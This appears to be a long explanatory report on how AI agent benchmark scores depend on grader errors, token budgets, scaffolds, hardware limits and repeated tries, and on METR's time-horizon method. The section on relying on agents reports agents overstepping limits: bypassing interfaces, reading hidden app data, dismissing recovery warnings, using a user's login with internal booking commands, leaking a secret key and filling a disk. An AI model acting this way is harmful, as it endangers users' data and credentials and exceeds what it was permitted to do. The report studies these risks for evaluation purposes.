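These figures don't support a close ranking. Anthropic changed some tasks and grading for its test of Fable 5.1, and OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a subset of tasks that run offline. Snorkel AI lists two results for Opus 5 at the same effort and tool settings, one of them 13 points lower at 31.4%, and doesn't explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues advise comparing scores only within one release of the benchmark.

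The ranking of agents also depends on the measure. Simular Sai has a higher partial score than Muse Spark 1.3 but completed far fewer tasks. A user who plans to finish the work themselves might prefer Sai, while one who wants the whole task done would probably choose Muse Spark.

Agents are also getting faster. In a simulation of response times, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

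### Failures that the grader got wrong

An audit of older and shorter tasks gives a better idea of how often computer-use graders are wrong. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 published runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including every one on which the models had disagreed.

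The audit found wrong verdicts in 23 runs (15.3%, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these (10.7% of all runs), the grader rejected a task the agent had completed. In the other seven (4.7%), the task was broken. Another five runs (3.3%) were unclear.

| Benchmark | Runs | Good work rejected | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
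| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

The type of fault depends on the benchmark's design. In WebArena, strict answer matching rejected an agent's correct list of five book recommendations from a forum. AssistantBench runs agents on the live web, where some encountered broken search engines or tests meant to keep out bots. One OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The audit found no errors in WorkArena, which checks specific records in a business system.

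The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. Five wrong verdicts out of 23 are compatible with a true error rate of about 10% to 42%. The reviewers also disagreed about how many verdicts were wrong, with shares ranging from 7.7% for one of the models to 20.2% for one group of people on the 104 runs that all four reviewed. Those runs were unusually hard to judge, but the published interval does not include such disagreement, only sampling error.

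Dong and colleagues selected only runs marked as failures, so their audit can't estimate false positives or show whether the benchmarks' overall scores are too low. Suppose an agent scores 60% and the grader wrongly rejected good work in 14% of the recorded failures, the rate for OSWorld in this audit. Correcting those verdicts would add 40% × 14%, or 5.6 points. If 9.3% of the recorded successes were also wrong, correcting them would bring the score back down to 60%.

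The 15.3% rate will probably rise as agents improve, because faulty tasks will make up a larger share of their remaining failures, as they do in a hard split.

### Why agents fail

The audit left 122 genuine failures. Dong and colleagues looked for the earliest mistake that made each run fail and sorted these mistakes into three tiers:

- **Planning and specification (43 failures, 35.2%):** The agent kept returning to a plan that didn't work (20), violated part of the instruction (18) or relied on a feature that didn't exist (5).
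- **Execution and grounding (17 failures, 13.9%):** It clicked the wrong place or control (9), gave a tool invalid input (6) or lost information from an earlier step (2).
- **Verification and feedback (48 failures, 39.3%):** It repeated an action that had no effect (36), stopped too early (8) or failed to check its work properly (4).

Six of the remaining failures fit none of the tiers, and eight were too ambiguous to classify. In one WorkArena run, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing no results. The tiers are less certain than the verdicts because the two language models agreed only moderately on the tiers (kappa = 0.41).

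Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that agents struggled to click in the right place, but wrong clicks caused only 9 of the 122 failures in the later audit.

On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, agents more often lost track of the job as a whole. In one task, the agent acts as an accountant's assistant and fills in a purchase order form according to a manager's messages. While it works, the manager raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. Agents often kept following the old rules or corrected only part of the form. In another task, an expense claim, agents lost exact details from one program by the time they needed them in another.

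Other failures had more to do with timing or specialist knowledge. On a hotel booking site, a pop-up kept moving, so its close button was no longer where the screenshot had shown it when the agent clicked. A person would hardly notice this problem. In a design program, an agent built a metal bracket that looked right but had the wrong dimensions, earning a partial score of 0.35. Recovering from mistakes and repairing them together took up less than 7% of the agents' activity.

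Yuan and colleagues conclude that agents are weakest when they have to find and keep track of facts that the instruction doesn't give. They base this mainly on individual runs, which reviewers read to judge whether the agent had reached a particular difficulty and failed because of it. These readings are better evidence of a cause than scores are, but they depend more on the reviewers' judgment. The scores alone don't show that hidden facts are the main weakness. Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 50.4% on tasks that depend on them, slightly above its average, and only 43.9% on tasks that require visual precision.

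### Relying on an agent for computer work

A score of 86% on OSWorld-Verified is good evidence that an agent can do most short, routine jobs in common Linux programs, but weak evidence that it can do an afternoon of connected office work. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified but completed 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are closer to work an employer might assign, and an agent that completes 44% of them could save a person a lot of time. But someone would still have to review the results, because an incomplete expense claim can look finished. The user can't tell from a partial score of 78% which details are wrong or how long they would take to fix. The benchmark's 108 tasks also leave out many occupations.

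Neither the completion rate nor the partial score measures whether the agent worked safely. OSWorld 2.0 includes eight checks for harmful side effects, such as damaged documents or exposed passwords, but reports them separately. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 uploaded a software project containing a secret access key that it had seen while working, and still received a full score. In another, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk.

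Yuan and colleagues also examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 for risky ways of getting around obstacles. In about a third of the runs, the agent bypassed the normal interface, for example by changing system settings or forcing programs to close. In about 14%, it read hidden application data.

Some of these shortcuts are harmless. A script, for example, is often the best way to edit a spreadsheet. But one agent repeatedly shut down an office program and dismissed its document recovery warnings, which could have lost a real user's unsaved work. On the hotel site, GPT-5.5 found the internal commands behind the booking page, used them with the user's login, and received full marks for the task. An employer would learn more from the share of tasks an agent completed without setting off any safety check than from the completion rate.

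## How budget, scaffold and chance change the score

Besides the model, a pass rate depends on the agent's budget, its scaffold, the machine it worked on, and chance. Any of these can change a score by more than the few points that usually separate the leading models, and one of them may explain the 13-point gap between Claude Opus 5's two scores on OSWorld 2.0.

### What a larger budget adds

Evaluators cap an agent's budget mainly to keep tests affordable and comparable. AISI wrote in March 2026 that until recently these caps rarely changed results, because many models stopped making progress early and a larger budget only made their failures more expensive. AISI capped its own security tests at 2.5 million tokens per task to compare results over time, and acknowledged that this understates what the best models can do.

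In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed how large the understatement had become. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) describe the main experiment behind it in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, with caps of 5 to 30 million tokens. When a run's history grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary so that the agent could continue. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run, and one correct answer was enough to pass. In half the runs, the agent learned its score after each submission.

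| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

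The two programming benchmarks gained little because some evaluators already allow large budgets for them. According to AISI, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%, so a limit of 1 million considerably understates what agents can do. On HealthBench, every model leveled off within the usual budget. Extra tokens seem to help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

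The gain on Humanity's Last Exam overstates what longer thinking achieves, because part of it comes from extra guesses. The gain was 15.5 points when agents learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they didn't. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

That objection applies less to AISI's security tests, since a real attacker also finds out whether an attack worked. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's main suite only when given 10 million tokens or more. In a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

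Newer models gain more from the extra tokens. On FrontierMath, the scores of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 leveled off early, while those of later models generally kept rising. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Savings in tokens were smaller and less regular.

The token cap therefore greatly affects a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model is predicted to complete with a given probability. At 80% probability, one recent model's horizon on AISI's security tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the strongest models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Across models released over the past year, horizons grew about 60% faster at the higher budget. AISI had earlier estimated, using the small cap, that horizons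 double every 4.7 months. At a rate 60% faster, they would double every 2.9 months.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token cap cuts them off first. AISI compared human completion times with the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks and 78 security tasks, and found that the tokens needed grow roughly in proportion to human time. Its rule of thumb implies steeper growth, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one, which is about 1,000 times the tokens for 60 times the human time. AISI has not yet published the full analysis, so the exact relationship is uncertain.

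### How a cap can reorder models

Suppose model A solves 40% of a benchmark within 1 million tokens and 45% within 10 million, while model B solves 30% and 60%. A leads by 10 points under the smaller cap and trails by 15 under the larger one, and both results are correct.

The effect of a budget limit also depends on whether it is set in tokens or dollars. In their leaderboard runs on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion, so a tight token limit would hurt Sonnet 5 more. A dollar limit might not, if Sonnet 5's tokens were cheap enough.

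Plotting score against tokens or cost shows where one model overtakes another. It also shows whether the score was still rising when the evaluator stopped, in which case the final figure is only a lower bound on what the model can score. Readers can use the part of the curve that matches the budget they care about, such as the low end for a company with little to spend or the high end for a government worried about well-funded attackers.

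One set of long runs is enough to plot the score at every budget up to the length of those runs. The evaluator records how many tokens each successful run had used when it succeeded, then counts that run as a failure at every smaller budget. This may understate performance at small budgets, since an agent told it had fewer tokens might have worked differently.

METR (2026) described plotting human and agent performance on the same chart, with both costs in a common unit such as dollars. Its curves for agents usually flatten sooner than those for people. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that human costs rise roughly in line with the length of the task, so an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. If an agent's curve flattens and the human one doesn't, hiring a person makes more sense beyond some point, but a single pass rate can't show where that point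 is.

### One model in several scaffolds

Scaffolds greatly affected the scores of some earlier models. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the tools Brand and Denain used, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with the Agentless scaffold. In Brand and Denain's tests, some models often failed to call the tools correctly, which ended the attempt.

The scaffold's effect on the score also depends on the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). On SWE-bench Verified, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists the same model at 76.8% in a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% in a much richer one.

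The newest models seem to depend less on the scaffold. In November 2026, Park, Yu and colleagues ran five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 100 programming and command-line tasks (*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*). Pass rates were similar with Claude Code, Codex and a bare scaffold that had only a command line and no standing instructions. With only 100 tasks, though, the comparison could easily miss a real difference of several points.

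Models sometimes score at least as well in a simple scaffold as in others. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared four models in a simple scaffold, mini-swe-agent, with the same models in three other scaffolds, on 58 chains of programming tasks. No model scored higher outside mini-swe-agent, and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 29.3 points lower in Codex, where it more often broke tests that should have kept passing.

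Small experiments can exaggerate the effect of the scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks from tau-bench. GPT-4o scored 66.7% in one scaffold and 40.0% in another, a difference of four tasks. But when the study repeated one Claude Sonnet 4.6 run with nothing changed, the score rose from 73.3% to 86.7%, a difference of two tasks. All three models did worst in the same scaffold, so the effect is probably not all due to chance.

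Scaffolds have a clearer effect on cost. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold sends it the whole history again at every step. Providers charge less for text they have already stored, but at the prices Park and colleagues paid for Opus 5.5, each reread of 100,000 stored tokens still costs 2.2 cents, as much as writing 1,000 new ones. Claude Code also starts each call with about 12,800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, compared with 240 for the bare scaffold. Claude Code and Codex often cost twice as much as the simple scaffolds for about the same pass rate.

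In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev found up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task, while pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds. The scaffold's effect on token use varies by model. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in a scaffold called Pi, but GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every scaffold.

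### A common scaffold or each developer's best

A common scaffold removes one difference between the models being compared, but it may still favor one of them, because developers train and adjust their models for particular tools and the scaffold may resemble one company's tools more than another's. A developer's own scaffold is closer to what its customers will use, but the score then reflects the company's engineering as well as its model. The choice can change which model scores higher, as it did when CAIS put GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the same scaffold and their order reversed.

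*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, although the second estimate is very uncertain and could be as high as 0.58. Where agreement is low, a model that ranks first when all models share one scaffold may do so largely because of which scaffold was chosen. The paper recommends testing with several scaffolds to support claims about a model. When the claim is about a product, the scaffold is part of what the evaluator is measuring.

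Running everything several times is expensive, so many evaluators will use only one scaffold. They can at least report each score as belonging to a model and scaffold together, as Epoch AI does for Terminal-Bench. How much each contributes to the ability to finish long tasks is still, as Chen and colleagues put it, an open measurement problem.

### Memory, time limits and server load

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that varied only the computing resources available to the agent. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated that amount as a hard limit and shut down any container that exceeded it, even briefly. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six settings, from this strict limit to no limit.

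With three times the recommended resources, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of the interrupted runs would have failed anyway. With no resource limit, these failures fell by another 1.6 points and the score rose by almost 4 points, because the extra memory let agents use previously impossible methods. In a statistics task, `bn-fit-modify`, some models first install several large software packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, but a model that writes the mathematics itself can still pass.

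Scores under the strictest and most generous settings differed by 6 points. Evaluators' settings are unlikely to differ that much in practice, and scores across the moderate settings varied by just under 2 points. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt any lead below 3 points unless the evaluators document and match their settings.

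The mini-swe-agent scaffold stops any command after 30 seconds, so in the tests for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* its agents had to run slow jobs in the background and wait. The two other scaffolds had no such limit, but their version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, differed from the grader's. In 13 attempts, the grader crashed after an agent rebuilt part of a project with the scaffold's version.

Server load is harder to assess. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it hasn't measured the effect. Running a test on several days would average out some of the variation. To deal with resource and time limits in version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team tested with plenty of spare resources, chose settings that no longer affected the results, and gave every task eight hours.

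### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Even with identical settings, an agent can pass a task on one try and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, analyzed 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that the score from a single run of the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. Averaging ten independent runs would cut a standard deviation of 1.5 points to about 0.5, but it wouldn't reduce the error that comes from testing on a limited sample of tasks.

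Repeated tries allow two very different scores. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, five tries give

pass@5 = 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97%

pass^5 = 0.8⁵ = 33%

Pass@5 suits a programmer who can test five patches and keep one that works, while pass^5 suits a company whose agent issues refunds, because every mistake affects a customer.

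Real results don't follow these formulas, because some tasks are much easier for an agent than others. Suppose an agent always passes half of the tasks and has a 60% chance on each of the rest. It still averages 80% per try, but it passes all five tries on 54% of the tasks. If it always passed 80% of the tasks and always failed the others, both measures would be 80%. Tries can also share a cause of failure, such as an overloaded server or files left over from an earlier run. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested the assumption that tries are independent and found systematic violations.

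To estimate pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of five tries, evaluators have to repeat each task and count the successes. If an agent passes 8 of 10 tries, the estimate is the share of possible groups of five tries that contain only successes, which is 56 of 252, or 22%. Evaluators then average over tasks. Zero successes in 10 tries gives an estimate of zero, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that this doesn't mean the agent can't do the task. An agent with a 20% chance of passing each try would fail all ten about 11% of the time.

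The largest of these tests covers 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 tries at each. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) report in *One Success Isn't Reliability* that Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of tries and passed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If the tries were independent and the tasks equally hard, it would have passed only about 0.03% of the tasks every time. Kimi K3 succeeded on 57.4% of tries but passed only 17.6% of the tasks every time. The two models differ by 9 points on single tries and 30 on repeated success, so repetition can separate models that look fairly close on an ordinary leaderboard.

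The score also depends on how a token budget is divided among tries. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that had the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The average score rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-bench Pro, because a short run often ends before the agent has got far enough. To benefit from ten runs in practice, a user needs a way to recognize a successful one.

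### Whether computer-use agents repeat their successes

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) reported in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* that an agent running GPT-5 completed about 78% of OSWorld tasks in at least one of ten tries, but only about 36% in all ten. They then looked for the causes of this inconsistency, using three tries per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 70.2% of tries and passed 61.2% of the tasks all three times.

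Removing randomness from the model's output had mixed effects. The share of tasks passed every time rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA, a small model, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude's share from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Clearer instructions helped more, raising GPT-5's share from 45.4% to 57.6% and Claude's to 67.3%. However, the new wording drew on the graders' code, so some of the improvement may come from fixing tasks that had hidden requirements, a known fault in OSWorld, rather than from steadier behavior.

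### Speed and cost on a desktop

Two agents with the same score can differ widely in time and cost. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents on identical virtual machines, using 50 OSWorld tasks chosen to represent the whole set. Kimi K3 matched GPT-6 Astra's score but took 4.4 times as long per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Astra at its highest reasoning setting both scored 91.6% and took about two minutes per task, but Flash cost $0.11 per task and Astra cost $0.71.

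On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, Astra had the best scores at every speed. Its partial score averaged 75.0% in about 15 minutes per task, for $7.39. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59.9% for $2.91. In OpenAI's own simulation, Astra had taken about 40 minutes per task, so timings depend on test conditions as much as scores do.

More reasoning sometimes saves time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older model, took 492 seconds per task at its low reasoning setting and 268 at medium, while its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. At the low setting, it kept repeating actions that didn't work. Shortening the delay between an action and the next screenshot can also slow an agent down. Aggarwal and colleagues cut this delay from two or three seconds to less than 30 milliseconds. Astra then sometimes received a screenshot taken before a window had opened, and had to wait and look again.

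### What a comparable result must state

To compare two pass rates, a reader needs the following for each:

- the exact model and reasoning setting, and the release of the benchmark
- the scaffold and its version
- the limits on tokens, steps, time and money, and the share of runs that reached one
- how many answers the agent could submit, and whether it learned if they were right
- the memory and processing power guaranteed to each task, and the level at which the system shuts a container down
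- the number of tries per task, how the evaluator combined them, and how often the agent passed every try
- the average tokens, time and cost per task.

The share of runs that reached a limit is especially useful and takes only one line to report. When McFadyen and colleagues told agents whether their answers were right, 13.2% of Terminal-Bench runs ran out of tokens, compared with 0.3% on SWE-bench Pro. Letting those runs continue could therefore have added at most 13.2 points to the Terminal-Bench score and 0.3 to the SWE-bench Pro score.

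To measure trends over time, evaluators have to state the test conditions and also run old and new models under the same protocol and over the same wide range of budgets.

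## Measuring agents by the length of task they finish

METR rates AI agents by their time horizon because, unlike a pass rate, it has no upper limit. An agent's time horizon is the human working time of tasks on which it has a predicted 50% chance of success. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at about four minutes. By November 2026, the best models had reached about a working week. Horizons have clearly grown very fast, but the horizon of any one leading model is much less certain because METR has had few tasks long enough to challenge it.

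### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure used until late 2026:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has an automatic grader. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest more than 20 hours.
2. Skilled contractors do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If METR has no reliable times, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.
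3. An agent attempts each task six times, within limits on tokens and time. Reviewers then check for cheating and for runs that ended because the budget was too small.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

The geometric mean of n times is the nth root of their product, and one very slow person raises it less than they would raise the ordinary average. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

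The curve in step 4 is the logistic curve of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of the task's difficulty:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *k* is the slope. Each time the task length doubles, the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by *k*.

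Suppose an agent has a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. The task must therefore be shorter by 1.39 / 0.6, or about 2.3 doublings, which is a factor of about five. The agent's 80% horizon is 16 / 5, or about 3.2 hours. On a 32-hour task, its predicted success rate is 35%.

The same curve puts the agent's 99% horizon at about five minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

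A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people timed are outsiders who have to learn things about a project that a regular employee would already know, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

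### How small errors add up

Long tasks are harder partly because they give an agent more chances to make a mistake. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) suggested that agents often had the skills for individual steps but struggled to string many of them together.

In the simplest model of this, every step succeeds with the same probability, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task. An agent that gets 99% of steps right then completes a task of 300 steps with probability

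0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%

The same agent would have an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. If it got 99.5% of steps right, it would have an even chance at 138 steps, and its success rate on the 300-step task would rise to 22%. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent has an even chance of finishing, though a test of single steps might not detect the gain of half a percentage point.

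This model fails when an agent can recover from its mistakes. A coding agent that introduces a bug can run the tests, see the failure and fix it. If the agent with 99% accuracy notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.1% of its steps leave an unrepaired mistake, and it completes the 300-step task 74% of the time. Its horizon then depends as much on how well it checks its work as on how rarely it makes mistakes. Some mistakes can't be undone, though, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

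If the risk of a fatal mistake stayed constant throughout a task, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a 16-hour task would have a 25% chance at 32 hours and about 6% at 64. METR's curve, with the example's slope of 0.6, gives 35% and 23%. The decline could be slower because agents recover from mistakes. It could also be slower because the tasks are of different kinds, and an agent that makes few errors on some kinds of work will keep passing long tasks of those kinds even if it never corrects a mistake.

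There is good evidence that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for a given agent. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if every run were independent and METR's curves were right, an agent's runs on a task would all have the same result about 60% of the time. In the data, this happens 83% of the time.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) uses METR's records of individual runs to study how the risk of failure changes during a task. Its results depend on assumptions that are hard to check, including that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. Success rates alone therefore can't show how much of their decline on longer tasks comes from accumulated errors.

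### How the scale ran out of long tasks

The first suite had 170 tasks, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* acknowledges that the ones that most affected the results mostly took contractors eight hours or less. In January 2026 METR replaced it with a suite of 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only five of the 31 had measured human times, compared with six of the earlier 14, and the rest had estimates.

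The table shows how the uncertainty grew as models approached the end of the suite. The first five results come from the January release. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR researcher, and follows a small correction to METR's method.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
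| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

A simplified case shows why the upper limit moves so far. Suppose an agent passes 70% of 31 tasks that each take a person eight hours, and that the slope is 0.6. Its horizon is then about 21 hours. But with so few tasks, its true pass rate could be from about 54% to 86%, which corresponds to horizons from just under 10 hours to about 66 hours. The slope is also uncertain, and if it were 0.3, the 70% pass rate would imply a horizon of 57 hours. Only tasks of 20 hours or more, on which the agent fails about as often as it succeeds, could narrow the estimate.

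Opus 4.6 had few such failures left. According to Cotra, 19 of the software engineering tasks were estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR could place the model at 16 hours or more but could not tell how much more. The scale has no maximum, but a task suite with too few hard tasks saturates as an ordinary benchmark does.

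New tasks also changed the estimated rate of progress. METR originally found that the length of tasks that agents could finish doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR attributes the change to a somewhat different mix of difficulty in the new tasks. The two trends also use slightly different sets of models, which may account for some of the change.

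### What the choice of curve does

As the suite saturated, METR's estimates depended more on how it analyzed the data. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure that had made the curves too shallow, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tested other reasonable analyses to see how much the estimates would change.

Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. As a test, METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

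This happens because a steep logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failure on a one-minute task. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. With the failures removed, the fitted curve was steeper and the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Random slips on easy tasks can therefore make a strong model look better at 50% and worse at 80%.

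METR tried other curves that allow for such slips, as well as methods that assume no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from these methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model, which is simpler than the one METR was using, best predicted results on held-out tasks.

A handful of tasks can affect a model's measured horizon even more than the curve does. Without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. METR's suite includes five of them, and Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.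 The model may be very good at the kind of optimization these problems involve. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned a more basic assumption of METR's curve, that every doubling of human time is an equal increase in difficulty. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data, and fitted one spline to all 26 models and 228 tasks.

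The result is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A 30-minute task in this suite is hardly more difficult for an agent than a two-minute task. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

The spline predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 of the study's measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the criticism changes the early part of the chart more than the recent part. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

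They also estimated each model's general ability from all its results and plotted it. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and the match with their own improved horizons was less close. METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of overall ability on these tasks even where they convert poorly into human time.

The flat stretch could recur in suites of longer tasks. Nobody knows whether a 200-hour task is much harder for an agent than a 50-hour one. If it isn't, the length of task a model can finish could double twice with little improvement in its ability.

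### Errors in the human times

METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exact, but people differ widely in how fast they work. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A task that an expert estimates at 16 hours could therefore easily have a true length of 4 hours or 64.

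Errors in the recorded task times don't simply cancel out, because the tasks with the longest times will include many that were rated too long by chance. A model that passes those tasks gets too much credit. METR's rough correction for this lowers the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

Leaving out failed human attempts, by contrast, lowers the measured horizons. Suppose ten people try a task, four finish in about six hours, and the other six give up after ten hours. The recorded length is six hours, but a typical contractor would have needed more than ten. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

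| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Source |
|---|---|---|
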